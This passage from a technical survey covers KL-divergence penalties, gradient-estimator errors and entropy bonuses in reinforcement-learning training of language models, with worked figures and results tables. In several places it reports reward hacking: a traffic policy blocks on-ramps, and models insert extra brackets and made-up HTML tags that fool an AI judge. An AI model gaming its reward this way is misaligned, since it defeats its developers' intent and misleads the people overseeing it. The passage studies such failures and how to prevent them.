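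A limit on the average KL divergence per token also allows more total divergence as answers get longer. At 0.04 nats per token, a 10,000-token answer can diverge by 400 nats in total. If the reference model gives each token of some passage a probability of 10%, forcing one of those tokens adds 2.3 nats, so 400 nats is enough to dictate more than 170 tokens word for word. If the total is limited instead, harmless changes of style add up over a long answer and can leave too little room for useful changes.

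### Pessimism about the reference or the reward

Cohen and colleagues do not recommend replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, which would be worse. A total variation limit of 0.05 lets a policy take an action 5% of the time even if the reference never takes it, whereas the KL divergence would then be infinite. They prove that under a total variation limit, only actions that maximize the reward become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted person.

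"RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do" proposes using a pessimistic imitator as the reference model instead. The imitator keeps a set of plausible descriptions of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three descriptions give two possible actions probabilities of (0.6, 0.4), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.3). The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3, and it asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. If the set contains the true description, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. A policy's KL divergence from the person is then no larger than its KL divergence from the imitator.

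If the descriptions disagree completely, the pessimistic imitator gives every action probability zero and can only ask for help. These requests must become rare over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite, but the need for a person never formally ends. Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator for a large model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but hesitate to recommend using one where mistakes could be catastrophic.

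*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to be pessimistic, since reward models can overrate answers unlike those in their training data. In its experiments, PPO needed no KL penalty with the pessimistic reward model. With the ordinary reward model, policies trained with the penalty did much better than those trained without it, so the penalty was useful against an overoptimistic reward model even though it offered no guarantee.

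### Similar actions, different states

A per-step average can be especially misleading for an agent whose actions change its surroundings. Suppose the reference policy has a 0.0001 probability of permanently leaving a safe state at each step, and a new policy has a 0.001 probability. While the agent is in the safe state, the new policy's KL divergence from the reference is only 0.0014 nats per step. But after 1,000 steps, the reference policy has left the safe state in 10% of runs and the new policy in 63%. The total divergence is about 0.9 nats, so a limit on the total would be more likely than a per-step limit to reveal the change.

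Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found this problem in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy took similar actions to it, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range.

The problem is provably general. For almost any penalty on differences between action probabilities, at any fixed strength, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalized objective while lowering the true reward. In the proof, the environment depends on the penalty, so the result does not rule out tuning a penalty to work in a known environment.

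Their alternative compares occupancy measures, which give the share of time a policy spends in each state taking each action. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r under the reference policy. Measuring both gains in standard deviations under that policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. If r is 0.9 and χ² is 1, the true reward is sure to rise once the proxy gain exceeds 0.44 standard deviations. The bound can prevent reward hacking, but it cannot promise an improvement, since in some environments no policy makes the right-hand side positive. It also requires finite standard deviations, which the 1/t² tail does not have.

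Chi-squared (χ²) divergence penalizes unfamiliar behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence. If a policy makes some behaviour 1,000 times as likely as the reference policy does, each occurrence adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9, to the average that gives the KL divergence, but about 1,000 to the average that gives χ².

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both divergences in five settings: the traffic simulator, the glucose simulator, a pandemic simulator, RLHF and a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. In the traffic simulator, the proxy reward was average speed, and a policy without regularization learned to block the motorway's on-ramps so that cars already on it could go faster. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

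| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No regularization | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Actions, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State-action occupancy, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
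| State-action occupancy, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

The ordinary KL penalty on actions prevented the collapse in every setting. But in the glucose setting it left the true reward no better than the reference policy's, while the occupancy penalties improved it by about a third. Penalties that compared states without actions were less reliable, and the χ² version scored only −2.18 on traffic.

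These results use the coefficient that gave each method the highest true reward, which a developer would not normally have access to. Laidlaw and colleagues did find that the occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of coefficients, but these penalties are harder to implement because the occupancy measures have no simple formula. Developers have to estimate the divergence from the output of a second network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

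In ordinary RLHF, the distinction between actions and states disappears. Each state is just the prompt and the text so far, so the total KL divergence over tokens already equals the divergence between occupancy measures. The only remaining choice is between KL and χ², and the difference between their results, 0.13, was smaller than the spread of 0.27 between KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction to matter for agents that hold long conversations or use tools, because the model's own tokens don't determine how a user or tool responds.

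## KL terms with the wrong gradient, and training without them (2025–2026)

The results on KL penalties described so far assume that training follows the gradient of the KL divergence, but several widely used programs for training language models don't follow it. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, traced the problem to the seemingly harmless shortcut of estimating the divergence from samples and then differentiating the estimate. They found the shortcut in the published pseudocode for GRPO and warned that it might affect open-source projects such as TRL and Open Instruct. Meanwhile, some developers had stopped using a KL term for tasks with checkable answers.

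### Estimating the divergence from samples

The exact KL divergence between two language models is a sum over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ answers of 1,000 tokens. Programs therefore estimate it by sampling answers from the policy and averaging over them. They can compute the divergence at each token exactly by going through the vocabulary, but it depends on the text so far, so they still need sampled answers to estimate the total.

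Write u for π_ref(y)/π(y), the reference model's probability for a sampled token y divided by the policy's. Three estimators are in common use:

K1 = −ln u

K2 = ½(ln u)²

K3 = u − 1 − ln u

K1 comes from the definition of the divergence, so it is unbiased. K3 adds u − 1 to K1. This term averages zero over the policy's samples, so K3 is also unbiased. In the earlier example, with a policy of (0.9, 0.1) and a reference of (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is 0.368 nats. K1 is 0.588 for the first token and −1.609 for the second, while K3 is 0.143 and 2.391, and both average 0.368. K2 averages 0.285, so it is biased.

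A single K1 estimate can be negative, although the divergence never is. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) describes K1 as notoriously noisy. Schulman's blog post *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020) recommended K2 as a good but biased estimate and showed how to remove the bias while keeping the noise low. The post was about measuring the divergence, which is a different task from reducing it.

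A program can put a KL estimate in the reward or in the loss. In the reward, it treats the estimate as a fixed number and subtracts β times that number, so training makes answers with high estimates less likely. In the loss, it adds β times the estimate and differentiates it with respect to the weights. Early RLHF put K1 in the reward. According to *SeRL* (2025), the newer algorithms RLOO and Reinforce++ do too, while GRPO puts K3 in the loss.

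### Why a correct estimate can have the wrong gradient

Changing the policy changes the average estimate in two ways: it changes the estimate for each sample, and it changes how often each sample occurs. Writing k for the estimate, the product rule gives

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇ln π].

Putting the KL estimate k in the loss gives only E[∇k], because automatic differentiation does not track how the weights affect sampling. Putting it in the reward gives only E[k ∇ln π]. Either placement can leave out part of the gradient, even if the estimate is correct on average.

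For K1, ∇k is ∇ln π. Its average is Σπ∇ln π = Σ∇π, the gradient of the total probability. This is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. K1 in the loss therefore adds noise to training but does not pull the policy towards the reference model, whatever the value of β. Since that half of the formula is zero, K1 in the reward supplies the whole gradient.

K3 in the loss pulls towards the reference, but its average gradient is that of KL(π_ref‖π), with the two models in reverse order. The entire pull comes from u − 1, a term included only to reduce noise. Tang and Munos point out that multiplying u − 1 by any number λ leaves the estimate right on average but multiplies the pull by λ. Two programs could therefore log the same divergence and regularize with very different strengths. K2 is a biased estimate, but in the loss it gives exactly the intended gradient.

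With only two tokens, one can work out every case. Let p be the policy's probability for one of them, q the reference model's, and z = ln(p/(1 − p)) the number that training adjusts (the logit). The intended gradient with respect to z is

p(1 − p)[ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))],

while K3 in the loss gives p − q. A positive gradient lowers p. Suppose the policy has raised a rare token from 0.01 to 0.5. The intended gradient is 1.15 and K3 in the loss gives 0.49, less than half as much. If the policy has instead raised a token from 0.5 to 0.99, the intended gradient is 0.045 and K3 in the loss again gives 0.49, about eleven times too much. It pulls too weakly on a policy that favours text the reference finds unlikely, and too strongly on one that has abandoned text the reference finds likely.

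K3 in the reward gives the intended gradient minus (p − q). The resulting gradient is 0.66 in the first example and −0.44 in the second, where the negative sign means that the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference. The table lists these figures alongside the training behaviour that Shah and colleagues observed in language models.

| Estimator and placement | Gradient at p = 0.5, q = 0.01 | Gradient at p = 0.99, q = 0.5 | Training |
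|---|---|---|---|
| Intended gradient | 1.15 | 0.045 | – |
| K1 in the reward | 1.15 | 0.045 | stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | 0.66 | −0.44 | collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | 0.49 | 0.49 | stable |

Reversing the divergence also changes which policy is best. Suppose the reference gives two answers equal probability, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 0.1, the best policy gives the worse answer about once in 22,000 times under the intended penalty and about once in 21 times under the reversed one.

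### What the errors did to training

Tang and Munos first tested the estimators on a choice among 100 options, where they could compute the exact gradient. Without a reward, the divergence grew when K1 was in the loss, probably because K1's noise moved the policy at random. K3 in the loss reduced the divergence, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. Once they added a reward, K3 in the loss led to the best policy for the reversed penalty.

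In a language model the error was much harder to see. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001, and training with K3 in the loss gave about the same reward at each level of divergence as training with the correct gradient. They suspect that the policy stayed close to the reference, where the order of the two models in the divergence hardly matters. In the two-token case with p = 0.55 and q = 0.5, for instance, both gradients are 0.050. The error mattered when the models started far apart. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the divergence alone, training with K3 in the loss made little progress.

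Shah and colleagues ran the broader comparison summarized in the table. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in the MATH dataset, with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 and with no penalty. K1 in the loss should have matched the runs with no penalty, and it did in the stable runs. But Llama's training was unstable at every coefficient except 0.1, and Qwen's was unstable at 1. The paper's accounts of Qwen at 0.1 conflict. The instability was probably caused by the added noise, which grows with the coefficient. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every coefficient in both models.

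GRPO's usual choice, K3 in the loss, was biased but stable. It can be stable despite the bias because the reversed divergence is also zero only when the policy matches the reference, so its gradient still pulls the policy towards the reference. But K1 in the reward scored higher on every evaluation. For Qwen at a coefficient of 0.05, the average relative gain was 6.2% on two sets of mathematics problems and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were unlike the training problems. For Llama, the gains were 15.9% on mathematics and 3.7% on science.

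Shah and colleagues conclude that unbiased gradients should be the default. Their comparison doesn't fully establish that the bias caused the lower scores, because the two configurations can apply penalties of different strength at the same coefficient. In the two-token example, K3 in the loss pulls eleven times too hard once the policy has become confident, and in these experiments stronger penalties lowered scores under both configurations. Qwen also kept a higher entropy with K3 in the loss, as expected from a stronger pull against confidence. Shah and colleagues say their measurements do not explain the difference in scores. Comparing each configuration at its own best coefficient would help separate the effect of bias from that of strength.

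They also put the same estimate in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient. In the table, the two K3 rows add up to 1.15 and 0.045, as expected. At a coefficient of 0.1, Qwen trained with K3 in both places beat Qwen trained with K3 in the loss alone. On the science questions, it also beat Qwen trained with K1 in the reward.

### Later tokens and normalized rewards

Correcting the gradient for each token separately is not enough, because a token also affects what comes after it. Suppose the policy and the reference assign the same probabilities to the first word of an answer, but one possible first word leads to a passage where they differ greatly. The penalty on the first word alone is zero, so differentiating token by token does nothing to discourage that word. The full gradient weights each token by the sum of ln(π/π_ref) over that token and all later ones. In Tang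 and Munos's imitation experiment, using the full gradient reduced the divergence faster.

K1 in the reward includes these later effects, but it can conflict with GRPO's normalization, which subtracts the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. When every answer in the group is correct, the rewards are equal, and without a KL term the group contributes nothing to training. If the program subtracts β times K1 from each reward before normalizing, the rewards differ only because of K1. Both these differences and the standard deviation are proportional to β, so β cancels, and the penalty on this prompt is as strong at β = 0.001 as at β = 1.

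*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the general case. It shows that for rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO's normalized updates increase 2 arcsin √P instead of the success rate P. Subtracting a KL estimate before a nonlinear step such as this normalization changes the objective, and the paper reports that training collapsed when this was done. It instead proposes normalizing the rewards first, then subtracting the sum of the KL estimates over later tokens. In the paper's main experiment with a large model, the model trained this way solved more problems within 16 attempts than one trained with a KL term in the loss, and its policy stayed closer to the reference.

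The two papers are compatible because Shah and colleagues used algorithms that do not divide by the standard deviation. But a developer who copies their recommendation into standard GRPO could run into the problem Yao and colleagues describe. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a handbook for practitioners, includes KL estimators among its training failures.

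### Recipes without a KL term

In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an open recipe for training reasoning models with no KL term. They trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems and reached 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They justified dropping the term in a few lines, writing that RLHF is meant to align a model without moving it far from where it started, but a model that learns long chains of reasoning can move a long way, "thus this restriction is not necessary".

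That argument shows that a KL penalty would get in the way, but not that removing it is harmless. The paper's next paragraph contains a better reason: the reward comes from an automatic check of the final answer instead of a reward model, because reward models are prone to reward hacking. The penalty then loses one of its main purposes, since the policy has no reward model to exploit. Dropping the penalty also saves memory because training no longer needs the reference model.

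Yu and colleagues report that the AIME score rose from 30% to 50% as they added changes one at a time, such as a higher upper clipping limit and skipping prompts that the model always or never solved. Removing the KL term was not one of these changes, so they did not measure its effect.

Others still copied the decision to drop the KL term. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training on very long outputs, cites DAPO and leaves the term out. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the later models trained without it, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. Shah and colleagues found that Prime-RL, a training library, appeared to have removed its KL loss. They advise users of two other libraries, veRL and SkyRL, to set options explicitly to get K1 in the reward.

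Later measurements mostly support leaving out the KL term for tasks with checkable answers. In Shah and colleagues' mathematics runs, lower KL coefficients gave higher scores. When they trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, the run with no penalty did best, ahead even of the run with K1 in the reward.

### Removing the penalty when the reward can be fooled

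Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models with and without a KL penalty on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward came from either a fixed rule that checked the answer or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that could see the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model answered correctly.

| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | AI judge, 0.5B model | AI judge, 1.5B model |
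|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularization | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and barely changed the larger one's. With the AI judge, the larger model improved by 18 points when trained with the penalty, but without it ended far worse than it began. The unpenalized models had learned to insert extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, which the judge rewarded. DAPO's reward is an automatic check, so dropping the penalty suits it, but developers who apply the same recipe to a reward that a model can exploit risk this kind of collapse.

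The last row is their own alternative, which does not limit how far the policy moves. A correct answer usually stays correct if the model rewords it slightly, but an answer that fools a judge with a particular string of brackets may lose its reward if one bracket is missing. Hacked rewards therefore tend to be sharp peaks. Gradient regularization steers training away from such peaks by maximizing

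J − γ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average proxy reward and γ is a coefficient. To estimate the effect of the extra term, the program computes the gradient at the current weights, takes a small trial step along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two. In one set of runs this lengthened each weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small cost next to the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

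The theory is that penalizing the gradient favours flat maxima, where similar actions rarely get very different proxy rewards. If the true reward changes smoothly, a large difference in proxy reward between similar actions must be a mistake, so fewer such pairs mean a more accurate proxy. The proof covers continuous actions with Gaussian noise, not text, and the smoothness assumption is doubtful for mathematics, where changing one digit can make an answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could steer a policy towards a reward error that happens to be flat.

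Their RLHF experiments gave the same ranking. The largest model in these comparisons had three billion parameters. On a set of general instructions, its answers beat reference answers 26.3% of the time before training, 44.2% after training without regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization. They tuned the strength of each method separately. But GPT-4.1-Nano supplied both the training preferences and the final judgments, so the test would miss any flaw in that model's judgment.

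Another option is to keep the KL penalty but periodically replace its reference model with the current policy. Each reset multiplies the best policy's probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β), so after i resets the best policy is the same as with the original reference and a coefficient of β/i. Resets can still work better than lowering β. On a summarization task judged by a gold reward model, a one-billion-parameter Pythia model won 78.1% of comparisons with resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference, and no fixed coefficient closed the gap. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gained nothing from resets, winning 82.0% with them and 82.5% without. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to flatter maxima, citing falls in both the gradient and the reward model's error late in each cycle.

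*GARDO* applies the KL penalty only to images that the proxy reward ranks much higher than two other reward models do. Penalizing about 10% of the samples was enough to prevent reward hacking, which suggests that a uniform penalty falls mostly on samples whose rewards are sound. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found that hacked answers were outliers in their reward model's internal representation. They penalize distance in that representation, so the policy can still use unusual wording.

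### Stale data and forgetting

A KL penalty can still be useful when the reward is reliable, particularly in asynchronous training. To avoid leaving machines idle, developers often have some of them write answers while others update the policy, so the answers come from a version of the policy that is several updates old. The gradient is then biased in all four configurations. The KL estimate can also be wrong. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that K3 measures the KL divergence only on tokens sampled from the policy itself.

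The penalty still helped. Shah and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, a number puzzle, at three high levels of delay. Training was unstable without a penalty, but stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, even with a coefficient of only 0.005. The result was similar for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. An inexact penalty for moving away from a fixed model was apparently enough to keep old data from destabilizing training.

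KL divergence is also closely linked to forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given answers. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old abilities, while the supervised ones lost a good deal.

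The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on prompts from the new task. A curve based on it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small image classifier that could be trained to completion. The classifier was shown a handwritten digit and could answer with any digit that was also odd or also even, so many different policies were equally accurate. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which perfectly accurate policy was closest to the original model and trained a network on labels drawn from it. This network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that closeness to the original model matters more than the training method.

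It is weaker evidence for adding a penalty, because none of their reinforcement-learning runs had one. They argue that reinforcement learning stays close to the original model because it learns from answers the model already gives and only makes the better ones more frequent. If so, training without a KL term may keep much of the benefit, at least while the training data come from the current policy. A stronger penalty also did not fully restore InstructGPT's reading comprehension.

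Shenfeld and colleagues put the original model first in their divergence, which is the reversed order that K3 in the loss penalizes, so GRPO's mistaken gradient might protect old abilities better than the intended one. Shah and colleagues' results do not support this, because the model trained with K3 in the loss scored worse on the science questions even though that divergence stayed lower. Those questions partly test whether mathematical training carries over to other subjects, so a direct test would have to compare the two gradients on abilities that the new task does not improve.

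## Entropy bonuses in language-model training (2025–2026)

The KL penalty includes an entropy bonus, so a recipe that drops the penalty, as DAPO does, also drops the bonus. In RLVR, a policy trained with neither usually comes to put nearly all its probability on a single next token at each step early in training. Researchers call this entropy collapse, and many blame it for the plateau in scores that tends to follow, because a model that keeps writing the same answer has little to learn from. Adding an entropy bonus, the obvious remedy and long a standard practice in games and robotics, has helped language models little and sometimes harmed them.

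### A curve that links entropy to scores

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems. Over runs of 2,400 gradient steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in score came in the first 200 steps. The two were so closely related that one curve fitted each run:

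R = −a exp(H) + b

Here R is the score on held-out problems, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b depend on the model and the data. The score reaches its ceiling of b − a when H reaches zero. A model whose entropy falls from 0.5 to 0.05 nats has made 92% of the gain that remained at 0.5 nats. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of training for the Qwen2.5 models and predicted the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

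They describe the model as trading entropy for reward until the entropy runs out and it stops improving. But the curve would look the same if entropy fell simply because the model was learning which answers were right. Distinguishing the two explanations requires keeping entropy from falling and measuring the effect on the score.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus whose coefficient rose whenever entropy was below its starting level and fell otherwise. Entropy dropped at first, then returned to around that level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and overtook that of the run without a bonus, although the curve fitted by Cui and colleagues implies that a model with its original entropy should have its original score. The curve therefore describes only training without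 such intervention, which is all that Cui and colleagues claimed, and its ceiling is not a limit on what the model can learn.

### Why learning lowers entropy

Cui and colleagues also explained the fall. For a policy that stores a separate number for each action, one step of natural policy gradient (a method related to TRPO) changes the entropy by approximately

−η Cov(ln π(a), A(a)),

where η is the learning rate, A(a) is the advantage of action a, and the covariance is over actions drawn from the policy. Entropy falls when the actions the policy already favours are also the ones that earn more.

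Suppose a policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the likely token is right and earns 1 while the other earns 0, their advantages are 0.1 and −0.9. The covariance is 0.198, so entropy falls by 0.198η. If the unlikely token is right, the covariance is −0.198 and entropy rises by the same amount. The first case is more common because a pretrained model is usually right when it is confident. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was larger on easy problems than on hard ones.

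On this account, a model that starts out well informed will lose some entropy simply by learning. The loss is also spread very unevenly across tokens. At the first training step, covariance averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%.

### What the standard bonus did

Cui and colleagues tried the standard bonus at four strengths. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 hardly affected entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. At 0.005 entropy held steady, but the model scored no better than the others. A KL penalty towards the reference model also kept entropy stable but lowered the scores.

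The coefficient that worked for them, 0.005, failed when Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*. Entropy exploded at step 40. The model's probabilities for the first token of an answer had become almost uniform over the vocabulary, and it wrote strings of meaningless tokens. At 0.001, the bonus did little or nothing to control entropy. Jiang and colleagues had also raised PPO's upper clipping limit, which increases entropy by itself and may help explain the different result.

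A fixed coefficient can also stop working partway through a run. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) gives an example in which entropy was stable at first but swung wildly after step 200, while the score levelled off.

### From ten actions to 150,000 tokens

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRE* that an Atari game offers about ten actions, while a language model chooses among about 150,000 tokens. Suppose one choice earns a reward of 1 and every other choice earns 0. With a bonus coefficient of 0.1, the policy that maximizes reward plus bonus makes the right choice about 22,000 times as likely as any one wrong choice. That policy picks the right choice 99.96% of the time among ten actions but only 13% of the time among 150,000 tokens, because there are so many more wrong choices.

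Language models also start with lower entropy. A new game-playing agent acts more or less at random, whereas a pretrained language model already assigns a low probability to nearly all tokens at any given position. *EntroPIC* (2025) gives this low initial entropy as the reason weak bonuses fail to preserve exploration and strong ones damage performance.

A smaller coefficient reduces the harm at each token, but the harm accumulates over an answer. If each token has a 0.001 chance of derailing the answer, and a derailed answer never recovers, 60% of 512-token answers avoid derailment but only 0.03% of 8,192-token answers do. In many games, a player can recover from one bad move.

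Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with entropy bonuses under different limits on answer length. On the MATH problems, bonus coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy when the limit was 512 tokens, but every coefficient they tried reduced it at 4,096 tokens and above. On the number puzzle Countdown, the weakest bonus helped at 32 tokens but not at 512. Compared with no bonus, a coefficient of 0.01 lowered Countdown accuracy by 30 points at 32 tokens and by 64.1 points, to zero, at 512.

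The direction of the effect fits their explanation, but its size does not fit the simple survival formula. With a coefficient of 0.001 and a limit of 8,192 tokens, the small model lost only 0.4 points on MATH, and a seven-billion-parameter model gained 0.1. Even if the answers were only 500 tokens long, a loss of 0.4 points would mean a derailment chance of about 1 in 70,000 per token. Models can correct some of their mistakes, and many answers end well before the limit. The test also missed part of any damage, because Huang and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens, those making up 70% of the probability, which cuts off most of the tail that the bonus inflates.

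Shen's theory brings vocabulary and length together. Suppose training has almost converged, so that the gradient is no larger than a small number g. The reward that the policy still misses is then at most

g²/(2λC) + λ(T ln N − ln M),

where λ is the bonus coefficient, N the size of the vocabulary, T the maximum length, M the number of best answers, and C a number that depends on how well the policy covers them. Without a bonus, the bound is proportional to g instead of g², so the first term expresses the faster optimization that earlier theory had found. The second term is the price, and it grows in proportion to length but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary. For 3,072 tokens, a vocabulary of 150,000, one best answer and a coefficient of 0.002, it comes to about 73. Since a correct answer earns 1, the bound guarantees nothing. That leaves room for great harm from the bonus without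 proving that any occurs.

In a small artificial problem with 100,000 actions, Shen found that the entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when five or fewer were.

### Repairs to the bonus, and substitutes for it

Several fixes keep the bonus but stop it from rewarding unlikely tokens. Huang and colleagues compute entropy only over the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 99%, after rescaling those probabilities to sum to 1. If a single token's probability exceeds 99%, the bonus is zero. Widening the set to 99.9% lowered the Countdown score from 67.0% to 65.7%, as expected if unlikely tokens cause the harm.

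Jiang and colleagues restrict the tokens in a similar way and also apply the bonus only at the most uncertain positions in an answer. These positions often contain words such as "Then" that determine the direction of the reasoning. Their method penalizes entropy's squared distance from its initial value rather than maximizing entropy. Without the initial value as a target, average accuracy fell from 46.1% to 30.6%, even at a coefficient of 0.0001.

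Shen's "clamped" entropy leaves out the least likely tokens and adjusts its coefficient to keep entropy within a chosen range. It probably succeeds for a different reason from the one the theory gives. Read literally, the definition discards only a third of the vocabulary in one of the main experiments, which reduces ln N from 11.9 to 11.5.

Cui and colleagues dropped the entropy bonus and acted directly on the tokens with the highest covariance. They calculate each token's covariance by subtracting the batch averages from its log-probability and advantage, then multiplying the results. Clip-Cov removes the gradient from 0.02% of tokens, chosen at random from those with high covariance. KL-Cov penalizes changes from the policy that generated the answers, but only on the tokens with the highest covariance, at most 0.2% of the total. On seven mathematics benchmarks, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B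 rose from 38.6% to 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 45.8% to 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov.

The table shows the results of three other groups. Each figure is the percentage of problems solved, averaged over repeated attempts and, in the first three rows, also over several benchmarks. "Restricted bonus" refers to each group's own method.

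| Study | Model and test | No bonus | Standard bonus | KL-Cov | Restricted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five benchmarks | 44.2 | 44.5 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| Shen | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, six benchmarks | 45.0 | 45.2 | – | 46.8 |
| Shen | DeepSeek-R1-distilled-Qwen-1.5B, six benchmarks | 61.6 | 62.5 | – | 64.4 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 57.0 | 56.6 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
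| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Countdown | 64.1 | 63.2 | 66.5 | 67.0 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH | 73.5 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Countdown | 72.4 | 72.6 | 73.4 | 75.3 |

The standard bonus changed every score by less than one point. It did save time in Shen's first experiment. Plain GRPO took 57 GPU-hours to reach its best score, while the model reached that score in 49 with the standard bonus and 35 with the clamped version.

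The restricted bonuses scored highest in every row, but each group tested its own method, on models of at most seven billion parameters. Shen also reported each method at the checkpoint with its best test score, which inflates all the results. Other groups' tests of Cui and colleagues' methods give reason for caution. KL-Cov gained between 0.3 and 2.4 points, and Clip-Cov scored 43.0% in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, worse than no intervention.

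Developers can also change entropy through PPO's clipping limits, which are meant to restrain the size of updates. The upper limit stops rare tokens in good answers from becoming much more likely, and the lower limit stops tokens in bad answers from becoming much less likely. In the mathematics experiments of *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower one reduced it.

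DAPO uses this effect by raising the upper ε from 0.2 to 0.28. Jin and colleagues found that this prevented entropy collapse and even made entropy rise, while the same increase in the lower ε produced the worst collapse of all their variants. More updates on each batch of answers made entropy change faster in whichever direction it was already moving. When Cui and colleagues tested the higher upper limit, it helped early on, but training later became unstable. The smaller model finished at 38.8% and the larger one at 47.2%, behind both of Cui and colleagues' own methods.

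Another group of methods treats correct and incorrect answers differently. Jin and colleagues traced most of the entropy collapse to tokens with positive advantages, which in RLVR come from correct answers, and controlled entropy by adjusting the weight of those tokens. *EntroPIC* holds entropy near a target by continually rebalancing the weights of correct and incorrect answers. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (November 2026) proposes allocating entropy according to reward, and calls overall entropy an "ambiguous diagnostic rather than an objective to maximize".

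### High entropy and varied solutions

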